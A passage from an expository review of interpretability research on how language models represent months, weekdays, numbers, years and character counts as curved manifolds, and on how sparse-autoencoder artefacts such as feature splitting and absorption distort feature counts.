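The model's mistakes also fit the two-step method better than movement around a circle, which would be no harder past December than past May. In a test with intervals of up to 24 months, the model was right every time when the total was at most 12 but only 55% of the time when it was larger. Even when it gave the wrong month, copying its activations into an addition problem produced the correct total in 63% of cases. Many of the mistakes therefore seem to happen when the model converts the total to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse.

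The explanation is less complete for weekdays because the model has no obvious number for each day. The copying experiments gave the most consistent results when Monday counted as 5, but controlling the sum worked best when Monday counted as 2 and Saturday as 0. The researchers call this "messy" and don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

### How both results can be true

Engels and colleagues changed the model's answer by moving a point around the circle of months, while Feucht and colleagues found no sign that the model adds by moving around that circle. The results are compatible because the experiments examined different positions and different stages of the calculation.

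In the prompt "Four months from January is", moving the point at "January" to April's angle changes the starting month to April. A model that adds by rotation would then turn April by four steps and reach August. A model that adds numbers would convert April to 4, add 4 and convert 8 to August. Both methods give August, so the edit can't show which one the model uses.

The circle can therefore affect the model's answer by recording which month the prompt names, even though its shape plays no part in the addition. Twelve well-separated points in any other arrangement might work just as well for the addition, if later layers could convert each one to the right number.

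Feucht and colleagues also found that the circle at the starting month or day stays visible through the layers, even though edits at that position stop working after about layer 17. In the last third of the model, the circle has almost no causal effect on the answer, but a researcher who measured only its shape and size wouldn't notice the change.

A model's performance also depends on wording. Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% of the month problems correctly in their standard form, 51% when they were about a birthday and 19% when they were about the month a woman would give birth. GPT-2's failure on one wording therefore doesn't prove that it could never do calendar arithmetic, although its near-chance scores are no evidence that it can.

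### Moving along the ring of answers

A ring of days or months appears at the last position in the later layers, where the model prepares its answer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) examines this ring in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The researchers averaged the activations for all problems with the same answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the averages.

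The researchers compared two ways of changing one answer into another. Ordinary steering moves the activations in a straight line, while what they call manifold steering follows the curve. To go from Tuesday to Friday, for example, they edited the activations at 50 points along each path and recorded the probabilities of all seven days.

Following the curve moved the probability from Tuesday to Wednesday, then to Thursday and Friday. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and words unrelated to days sometimes became more probable than any day. On a perfect circle, the midpoint of a straight line between days three steps apart is 22% of the radius from the centre, far from any point that represents a day.

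Wurgaft and colleagues also compared the outputs after edits with the model's normal outputs. For both days and months, edits along the curve produced outputs about a third as far from normal as edits along the straight line did. Distances along the curve also correlated more strongly with differences between the output probabilities (0.99 for days and 0.89 for months) than straight-line distances did (0.89 and 0.53).

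The researchers then worked in reverse, choosing a smooth sequence of output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting path followed the fitted curve much more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 for days and 0.75 for months, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for the straight line.

These results are evidence that the ring's shape itself has some causal importance, because following the ring has different effects from cutting across it. But they concern a layer close to the output, in problems where the output is a day or a month. Wurgaft and colleagues say that the concept's geometry is directly visible in the outputs of such tasks, and that it is not yet known whether the method works for more abstract concepts such as refusal or flattery.

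### Seven days or a continuous ring

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) concluded in *Spokes, Not a Ring* that the ring of days behaves more like seven separate states. They tested whether the points between two days also have meaning in the model, as smooth steering seems to suggest. For example, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might stand for Monday night, or for uncertainty about which day it is.

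The first test measured sensitivity, which is how much later activations change when earlier ones change slightly. Previous work had found that activations from normal text often lie in regions of low sensitivity, with higher sensitivity between those regions. If the whole ring represents time continuously, sensitivity should be roughly even around it. If the ring contains only seven separate states, sensitivity should be low at each day and higher between days.

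Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the activations at the day's name around a ring in layer 2 and measured the effect at the final full stop in layer 28. Moving a given distance along the ring had little effect near each day and a much larger effect between days, so the effect increased in steps.

The map of the ring and the area around it has seven points of low sensitivity, one at each day. These low regions extend towards and away from the centre, like the spokes of a wheel. For movement along the ring, Llama 3.1 8B was 3.7 times as sensitive between the days as at them, and Mistral 7B was 6.7 times as sensitive. For movement in all directions together, the figures were only 1.12 and 1.30. In GPT-2 XL, the contrast was 1.34 along the ring and almost absent overall. The seven low points therefore appear consistently in the two newer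 models, but most of the contrast is along the ring.

This agrees with the smooth steering that Wurgaft and colleagues found. Gupta and colleagues used the same weekday problems and found that editing the day's name in layer 2 produced stepwise changes, while editing the answer in layer 28 produced smooth ones. Near the output, a blend of two answers translates almost directly into a blend of their probabilities. After an early edit, the many remaining layers can push a blended point towards one day or another. Smooth changes near the output therefore aren't evidence that the model represents a continuous range of times between the days.

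### Time of day and uncertainty

Engels and colleagues found some signs of continuity in Mistral 7B. When the phrase "very early on" came before a day in the prompt, the point for that day moved slightly towards the previous day, and "very late on" moved it towards the next.

Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B using sentences that combined a day with an exact clock time. But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. If the ring represented time evenly, each hour would take up about 2 degrees, and six in the morning and six in the evening would be about 26 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

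They also checked whether the model uses these shifts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the point for Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An edit of the same size in a direction away from the ring, based on the difference between "early" and "late", moved the predicted hour by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 the other. The activations at a day's name therefore affect the predicted hour, but through directions other than the ring.

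The test for uncertainty used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", which varied in how strongly they favoured one day. As the sentences became more balanced, the points stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre. If the arc between two days represented uncertainty, the points should have moved along it. When both days were equally likely, the points were on average 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was definite. For neighbouring days, the two groups of points were too close together to separate clearly.

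In these sentences, distance from the centre partly reflects how definite the text is about the day. Someone who interpreted greater distance as greater importance would probably rank "always on Monday" above "perhaps on Monday", even if both had equal priority in the model.

Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked for points between the days in 49,678 short excerpts from web pages, each ending with the name of a day. At first the points for each day seemed widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius. To see why, they replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six. Most of the scatter came from the earlier words, which shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shared shift, the spread fell to 0.23, and the points formed seven clusters.

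The ring's size also depends on where in the text one measures it. In the words after a day's name, its radius shrank to about a tenth of its radius at the name. A single measurement of size is therefore a poor guide to how important the concept is.

The case for seven states isn't conclusive. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the names of days from the model's possible outputs, the sensitivity pattern weakened but didn't disappear. They also say that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the regions that normal text produces, and that other ways of drawing the ring might give different results between the days. The days of the week may be an especially favourable example because there are only seven. Concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, might behave differently.

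If the conclusion holds, the model's computation in the early layers depends mainly on the seven points that represent days, and the arcs between them have little effect. The length of an arc then shows how far apart two days are, but it does not imply that the model uses the space between them.

### From small models to larger ones

The circles of days and months occur in several families of models. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, using a readout built from waves, which suits points on a circle. They fitted the readout to eleven months and tested whether it could identify the twelfth, repeating this with each month left out in turn. In all six models it identified 11 of the 12 months, and in a similar test it identified 6 of the 7 days.

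The one item the readout missed was always the first in the list, either January or Monday. When the researchers reversed the lists, it missed December and Sunday instead. They suspect that the readout fails at the position they number zero, so the error probably comes from the readout and not from how the models treat January or Monday.

Much less evidence exists about larger models. Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion parameters because they lacked the hardware, and their test didn't examine whether the models use the circles. The other groups' intervention experiments all used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the most capable models of 2026. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B and warn against assuming that other models add in the same way. A larger model might have the same circle of months but calculate with it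 differently. Testing this would require repeating the interventions on that model.

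## Spacing along curved representations

The days of the week are seven points, but numbers, years and places can take hundreds of values, which lie along a curve or surface called a representation manifold. The values needn't be evenly spaced. Tourist maps often enlarge the city centre because visitors need more detail there, and a model might likewise spread out a concept's most important values. Whether uneven spacing is evidence of this depends on what distance along a manifold means and what else can stretch it.

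### Distance along a manifold

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, work out when distance along a manifold matches distance within the concept, such as the number of years between two dates. They assume that the concept's values and the manifold's points correspond one to one, without jumps. They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine between their vectors depends only on the distance between the values and falls as that distance grows.

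With all vectors rescaled to length 1, the squared straight-line distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine. For small d, the cosine is about 1 − ad², where a is a constant for that concept, so the squared distance is about 2ad² and the points are about √(2a) × d apart. Adding up many small steps gives the same factor for a whole path, however much the curve bends. The straight-line distance between far-apart points may not be proportional to d, because the curve may bend back on itself.

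Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart. The fit was much better when they measured the distance between two years as the difference in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. This measure had a correlation of 0.99 with distance along the curve. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the last three decades of the century take up as much of the curve as the first seven.

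The theorem doesn't explain the stretching, because the researcher chooses the scale for the concept. The same curve can be described as evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale or unevenly spaced on the calendar. But some concepts don't need a special scale. In a text-embedding model from OpenAI, the dates of the year fitted an evenly spaced loop with a correlation of 0.97.

### Counting characters in a line

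The purpose of spacing is easier to see when researchers know what the model does with the curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input is tokens (words and word pieces) that don't come with their lengths.

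The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of their variance. Such a curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. A straight line would need only one dimension, but it would have to be very long to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable despite noise. Giving each count its own dimension would separate them all but require 150 dimensions.

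Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to those of its near neighbours and at right angles to all the others. Bending the curve to fit that pattern into a few dimensions produces ripples, in which the cosine between two counts falls below zero as the counts get further apart, then rises above zero again. We can easily calculate this trade-off for a closed loop, which in two dimensions is a plain circle. In five or seven dimensions, we can combine a constant with two or three equally strong waves, like those that make up the circle of months, and keep every vector at length 1.

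| Dimensions | Length of the loop (circle = 1) | Cosine a tenth of the way round | Cosine three tenths round | Cosine halfway round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.31 | −1 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.65 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.14 |

Each added wave makes the loop longer and neighbouring values easier to tell apart without lengthening any vector, but it uses more dimensions.

Two interventions tested whether Claude uses the curve. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit. The researchers could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the six-dimensional position for 42 with the average position for another count. Deleting the six dimensions had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break, so the curve mainly affects the prediction of line breaks.

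Later in the calculation, several attention heads (components that look up information at earlier positions) compare the count with the line width. Each head rotates the curve of counts so that it lines up with a similar curve for widths when a certain number of characters remain. One head's output alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the heads' combined output is an evenly spaced curve. Gurnee and colleagues measured this curve for fewer than 40 remaining characters, the range in which the model must determine whether a word fits.

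The curve of character counts has coarser resolution at higher counts. Ten entries in a learned dictionary cover the 150 counts, and the entries for higher counts respond to wider ranges. This could be because low counts are more common, since every long line passes through 10 characters but few lines reach 140. Or the model could be estimating the count by adding up token lengths, so its errors may accumulate along the line. Either explanation could hold even if low counts matter no more than high ones.

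### Efficient coding

According to efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience, a system with limited resources should represent common values more finely than rare ones. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) derive a version for a single quantity, in which the spacing around a value is proportional to that value's frequency.

One way to reach this rule is to assume that the values share a line of fixed length L, that noise is equally large everywhere on it, and that the system maximises the information the line carries. When noise is small, this means maximising

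Σ pᵢ log dᵢ,

where pᵢ is the frequency of value i and dᵢ is its share of the line. At the best division, moving a little length from one value to another gains nothing, so pᵢ/dᵢ must be the same for every value. Since the shares add up to L, this gives dᵢ = pᵢL.

For example, suppose the numbers 1 to 10 share a line of length 10 in proportion to how often each is mentioned. If 1 to 5 each get 16% of mentions and 6 to 10 each get 4%, each small number takes up a length of 1.6 and each large one 0.4. If noise typically shifts a reading by 0.5, the system will usually recognise a small number but often confuse a large one with its neighbours.

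Now suppose that mistakes about large numbers matter four times as much. If we multiply each term in the sum by its importance cᵢ, the best spacing becomes proportional to cᵢpᵢ. The greater importance exactly offsets the lower frequency, so every number gets a spacing of 1. The large numbers now have two and a half times the space that their frequency alone would give them, although the even spacing might suggest that the system treats all ten numbers alike. As in the toy networks, the geometry reflects the product of importance and frequency.

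The result also depends on the system's objective. If the system minimises average squared error instead, spacing is proportional to the cube root of cᵢpᵢ. With equal costs, the small numbers then get 1.23 each and the large ones 0.77. To infer costs from spacing, a researcher therefore needs to know the frequencies and the objective, and that noise is the same everywhere.

### Number lines

Numbers are a natural test because small ones are much more common than large ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted six million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in web text and found that frequency falls roughly as n^−0.77. He then measured the distances between 26 of these numbers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In the upper half of the layers, a logarithmic scale, on which 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100, always fitted the distances better than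 an evenly spaced one.

Efficient coding predicts this kind of compression, but less of it. If spacing were proportional to frequency, neighbouring numbers near 100 would be about 6 times closer together than those near 10. Under the cube-root rule, they would be 1.8 times closer. The best-fitting scale makes them almost 10 times closer. Cacioli suggests that the models may compress numbers so strongly because they have to fit them into a space shared with many other features. He also notes that his evidence is correlational, since he didn't retrain a model with changed frequencies.

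Tokenisation could also explain the compression, because larger numbers often take more tokens. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Number Representations in LLMs*, using random letter strings with the same token counts as the numbers. They applied PCA and compared the gaps between successive powers of ten, which would grow tenfold at each step on a linear scale and stay the same on a logarithmic one. In Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, each gap was 0.54 times the previous one for numbers and 0.53 times for letters, so length alone might explain the compression there. In Llama 2 7B, the numbers were in a clear order but the letter strings were not.

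Cacioli's results make tokenisation an unlikely explanation for the spacing in Llama 3 8B, which represents 25 of his 26 numbers as single tokens. Differences in the numbers' logarithms accounted for 55–63% of the variation in distance, while differences in digit count accounted for only 8–15%. When he tested nouns with matching frequencies, their arrangement followed their meanings and hardly reflected frequency. Frequency alone therefore doesn't place words along a compressed line, though it could still affect the spacing of words that already have an order.

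The measured spacing also depends on the method. For Llama 2 7B, AlQuabeh and colleagues found with PCA that each gap was 0.83 times the previous one. With a method that finds the directions that best predict the number, each gap was 2.6 times the previous one. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that the way they selected number-tracking neurons affected whether those neurons responded more strongly as numbers grew or peaked at a particular number. They conclude that models follow the efficient-coding prediction only partly.

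Resolution depends on spacing and also on how widely the points for each value scatter. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), a follow-up study, measured the scatter of each number across five sentences and found that it was greater for common numbers. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, scatter along the number line was about a third smaller near 100 than near 10. If the spacing is ten times narrower near 100, the resolution is only six or seven times coarser. This scatter is a rough substitute for noise, but it shows that variation with context takes up some of the extra room between common numbers.

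A model does not necessarily use well-organised spacing. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B arranged durations and physical distances logarithmically too, but did no better than guessing when Cacioli asked which of two was larger. This may be because the questions mixed units, and the models represented "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" differently. For numbers, he compared pushing the activations along the line with pushing them randomly. In layer 5 of Llama 3 8B, pushes along the line had 4.1 times the effect of random ones, though they still changed the answer's probability by only about three percentage points. In layer 23, where the logarithmic scale fitted best, they had only 1.2 times the effect. A researcher looking for priorities where the spacing was clearest would therefore have examined a layer that hardly affected these answers.

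### Years, dates and places

A model can space the same digits differently depending on what they stand for. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked twelve models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. Larger models distinguished best between years close to the present, and rated years as more alike the further they were from the present in either direction. When the prompt used the word "numbers" instead of "years" for the same digits, the ratings mostly followed an ordinary logarithmic scale that starts at zero. The digits were identical, so tokenisation can't account for the difference.

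These ratings agree with the stretched curve in GPT-2, although they don't measure distances between activations. Li and colleagues found a similar uneven structure in three text-embedding models, and take this as a sign that the structure comes from the training text. Models also rated pairs of future years as more alike than pairs of past years, which makes sense if few texts describe anything that distinguishes 2210 from 2220. Karkada and colleagues derive a curve of years from co-occurrence, but their symmetry assumption treats both ends of a century alike. For only the recent end to be stretched, neighbouring recent years would have to share fewer contexts than neighbouring early ones.

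Recent years are both more common in text and more useful to tell apart, so we can't tell from the years whether frequency or need shapes their spacing. A better test keeps the values the same and changes the task. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) gave three small models short texts about people and dates, followed by a question. A circle best described the representations of the dates when the question was who did something first, but clusters fitted best when it was who was born in a certain season. Each model's training was the same in both cases, so neither the frequency of the dates nor their tokens can explain the change.

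This is good evidence that the current task affects spacing. However, the method looks for a projection of the activations that matches each proposed shape, so the circle may still have been present when clusters fitted better. The result also concerns what a question requires at the moment, so it may be weak evidence about the model's lasting priorities.

Isolating a manifold is harder when the activations also hold many unrelated features. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, treats the activations as the sum of a part that depends on the concept and a part that depends on everything else. When the concept is the year, his method finds the smooth function of the year that a linear readout can predict best, then another function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It then finds the direction along which the model represents each function. Together,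 the functions and directions trace out the curve.

Modell applied this to the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B, and to the locations of 17,381 places in the United States. The functions he found for dates roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many of those for places picked out single states. Two places on opposite sides of a state line are therefore probably farther apart in the model than two places in one state that are the same number of miles apart. This may be because people write about music by decade and about places by state. The method also assumes that a work's release year is independent of its other attributes, but disco songs, for example, are mostly from the 1970s, so part of the curve may represent genre.

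Steering along the curve at the end of a title changed the release year the model gave. The effect was largest around layers 8 and 14, and there was almost none from layer 20 on. So the curve can affect the model's answers, but Modell multiplied the steering vectors by 100, which made the edits much larger than the differences between years in ordinary text.

### A map of the night sky

Positions in the night sky vary in two dimensions, so a model's representation could enlarge a whole region. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, studied seven open-weight models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They gave the models unfinished sentences about what lies near each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They then fitted a linear readout to all but one object and used it to predict that object's position. In six of the models, the best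 layers gave an R² of up to 65–85% and a median error as low as 12–21 degrees. The objects' arrangement matched a sphere better than a flat chart.

A model that gives more space to familiar regions might, for instance, place the stars of Orion farther apart than objects in an obscure part of the sky that are equally far apart in the real sky. The tests measured how well the whole map matched the real sky, not whether it enlarged any region. Moderate enlargement would also be hard to detect, because typical errors were about as large as a constellation's radius.

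Distance from the centre of the sphere wasn't a sign of importance either. Constellations were further out than stars, and objects that texts mention more often were, if anything, slightly closer in. The map's prominence depended heavily on the prompt. It appeared in the eight largest principal components when the sentence was about nearby objects, but was almost absent from them when the sentence was about, say, an object's temperature or discovery.

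The models may not need this map to locate a star. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked for coordinates directly, the models that reason before answering placed most objects within one degree. One of them was gpt-oss-120b, the only model of the seven without a clear sphere. The researchers didn't intervene on the sphere, so its effect on the models' answers is unknown.

### Comparing values and comparing concepts

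Within one concept, spacing is most informative when the values are equally common and appear in equally varied contexts. Suppose texts mention the 1930s and the 1960s equally often, but the 1960s take up twice as much of the curve in several separately trained models, with no more scatter around each year. If confusing neighbouring years also harms predictions more for the 1960s, the extra length is reasonable evidence that training rewarded finer distinctions there, but it wouldn't show that the model prefers one decade to the other.

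The same comparison doesn't work between concepts, because they have different units. In the theorem of Modell and colleagues, the factor √(2a) converts years into distance for one curve and degrees or characters for others. If we measure time in decades instead of years, the distance per unit becomes ten times larger even though the model hasn't changed.

Comparing the total lengths of two curves avoids the need to match their units, but the length depends on which values the researcher includes. A curve for the years 1500 to 2000 is longer than its section from 1900 on. Length can also include stretches that the model makes little use of, such as the gaps between weekdays in early layers. A concept with only two values, such as whether a mixture of cleaning products is poisonous, has no curve to measure, even if it is important.

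## Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders

Counting a concept's latents in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary might allow comparisons that curve length doesn't, since even a yes-or-no concept can have latents. But the latents are part of the autoencoder, not the model, so the count depends on what the autoencoder's loss rewards. If a dictionary has eleven latents for San Francisco and only one for another city, the model may give San Francisco higher priority, or the difference may come from the loss.

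### What the autoencoder's loss rewards

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder computes a strength fᵢ(x) for each latent from the model's activations x and replaces negative strengths with zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds the results to a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ.

Training adjusts both steps to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)|dᵢ|.

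*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used this version of the loss to train SAEs on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic released in 2024. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term penalizes the total strength of the latents, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The factor |dᵢ| prevents training from lowering the penalty just by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

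Neither term in this loss measures how the activations affect the model's output, so a feature's causal importance can affect the loss only if important features also fire more often or have longer vectors. Researchers have trained some other autoencoders on the output too.

Suppose a feature has an arrow of length 1, fires on a fraction p of tokens and doesn't overlap with other features. Without a latent for the feature, each firing adds 1 to the loss. With a latent in the right direction and λ = 0.1, the penalty lowers the best strength from 1 to 0.95, and each firing adds 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0975. The latent therefore reduces the loss by about 0.9 per firing, or an average of 0.9p per token.

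The imaginary danger feature for household cleaners fires on one word in a million, so a latent for it lowers the average loss by 0.0000009. A latent for a trivial feature that marks numbered lists and fires on one word in a hundred lowers it by 0.009, which is 10,000 times as much. The danger feature's arrow would have to be about 95 times as long as the list feature's for the two latents to lower the loss equally.

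Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this reasoning into a general model. They write the total loss as

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of latents for feature i and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains each time the feature fires. If every feature is simply on or off at the same strength, a dictionary with N latents should cover the N most common features. This model assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that different features don't overlap, and the researchers acknowledge that real SAEs break both assumptions.

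### How one latent becomes several

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of different sizes on a one-layer language model. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on base64, a code that writes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three for base64: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this "feature splitting".

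To see why splitting lowers the loss, suppose that two equally common kinds of base64 produce the activations (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3). One latent along (1, 0) covers what they share but leaves a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 each time. Two latents, one along each activation vector, remove that error, and with λ = 0.1 the loss per firing falls from 0.188 to 0.102. If base64 makes up one token in a thousand, the extra latent lowers the average loss by about 0.000086, roughly 95 times the reduction from the danger feature's first latent. A growing dictionary should therefore split base64 before it covers the danger feature at all.

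Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many latents in the larger ones were "dead", meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The table shows about how many latents in each dictionary did fire and how many covered San Francisco, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* uses to illustrate splitting.

| Latents in the dictionary | Working latents | Latents for San Francisco |
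|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 12 million | 11 |

The model was the same in all three cases, so San Francisco was equally important to Claude in each. A count of eleven features therefore doesn't show how important the city is, and only comparisons within one dictionary could be informative.

### How common a concept has to be

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also examined which concepts have a latent at all, testing 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, the researchers gave Claude a phrase naming it and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

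Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often its name appeared in text like the SAE's training data. In all three dictionaries, the chance of having a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of working latents, or about one token in a million for the smallest dictionary and one in 12 million for the largest. The danger feature would have about an even chance of a latent in the smallest dictionary and a good chance in the largest. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

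The threshold was similar for elements, cities, animals and foods, which suggests that subject matter had little effect beyond frequency. But the researchers didn't measure importance separately from frequency, and common names probably also matter more for predicting text. The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's, so a rare element might lack a latent because Claude represents it poorly or because the SAE saw too few examples.

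At least some of the gaps come from the SAE. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A combination of other latents can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### Curves use many latents

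Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle to see how many latents a single curved feature can use. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to reproduce every point. But a point at 45 degrees then needs two latents with strengths of about 0.71 each, for a sparsity penalty of 1.41λ, while a latent pointing straight at it would incur a penalty of only λ. The SAEs therefore lowered their loss by tiling the circle, which means covering it with more latents that each represent a shorter arc. The loss kept falling until the SAEs used dozens of latents.

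If the loss on each feature falls as n^−β when it has n latents, we can work out how a dictionary should divide its latents. At the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, so pᵢnᵢ^−(β+1) is the same for every feature, and

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)).

With β = 1, a feature that fires 100 times as often as another gets 10 times as many latents. With β = 0.05, roughly what Michaud and colleagues measured for spheres of six to eight dimensions, it gets about 80 times as many. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on or off, the manifold took up 97 million of the dictionary's 100 million latents, and the dictionary captured only 3 million features.

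The problem may be less severe in real dictionaries. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature varied in intensity, the SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Points on the circles of days that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 vary in this way. Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and found few latents with almost the same direction as another latent, but they leave open how much tiling occurs in practice.

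Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined this in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using five types of SAE. For each manifold, they chose latents one at a time, always adding the one that most improved the reconstruction. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. SAEs therefore do use more latents than they need to represent real manifolds, although this doesn't show that they use millions for any one manifold.

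The latents for years divided the curve unexpectedly. Some fired on years that share a last digit, while others carried information about the decade. For the days of the week, different latents responded most strongly to different days. A concept with many values can therefore have many latents because of its shape, even if it is no more important than a yes-or-no concept that needs only one.

The count also depends on how many latents the SAE can use at once. Bhalla and colleagues tested this while keeping the same 48 artificial manifolds of known shape and the same dictionary size of 512 latents. When about four latents could fire at a time, a small, fixed group covered each manifold. When more could fire, the SAE spread each manifold over many partly redundant latents.

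It can also be hard to tell which latents belong to a concept. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping latents with similar directions, but this method failed when Bhalla and colleagues tried it on nine latents for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping latents by how their firing depended on one another worked better. Latents that each cover part of a curve may point in quite different directions, so grouping them by direction can miss some of them.

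Labels are another source of error, because researchers often name a latent after the texts that activate it most. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that it activates more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The latent could be labeled as the bridge, San Francisco or landmarks, depending on how strong an activation must be for the researcher to count it.

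### General latents lose cases to specific ones

When one feature is a special case of another, an SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by combining them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *A is for Absorption* with four artificial features at right angles. The first fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four fired independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly.

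The researchers then changed the data so that the second feature fired only when the first did, just as a word can be "short" only if it starts with S. This produced what Chanin and colleagues call absorption. The general latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's direction became the sum of both features' directions, so it could represent both features by itself.

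With one latent per feature, the average penalty for these two features is (0.25 + 0.05)λ = 0.30λ. With absorption, the general latent fires on 20% of inputs, and the specific one fires on 5% with a combined length of √2, so the average penalty is (0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41)λ = 0.27λ. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so absorption lowers the SAE's loss while misrepresenting the general feature.

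In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fired on most words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that were on S-words with the share of S-words it fired on, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. A latent for "short" fired instead.

To test whether this second latent carried the missing information, the researchers removed latents one at a time and measured how strongly the model still favoured the correct first letter. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect, but the effect was no longer significant when they first took the "starts with S" component out of that latent's direction. The component was small, but the latent compensated by firing about five times as strongly as the general latent normally would.

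This makes both the count and the causal importance of a general concept hard to measure. Counting only the main latent for "starts with S" would miss the information in the "short" latent, and deleting only the main latent would lead to an underestimate of how much the model uses first letters. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those that used fewer latents at a time. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information or the main latent still fires weakly.

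### The units change with the dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger dictionaries combine concepts as well as splitting them into finer parts. If so, researchers can't count on a large enough dictionary to reach the smallest concepts. The paper's example has three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and use only the "blue square" latent.

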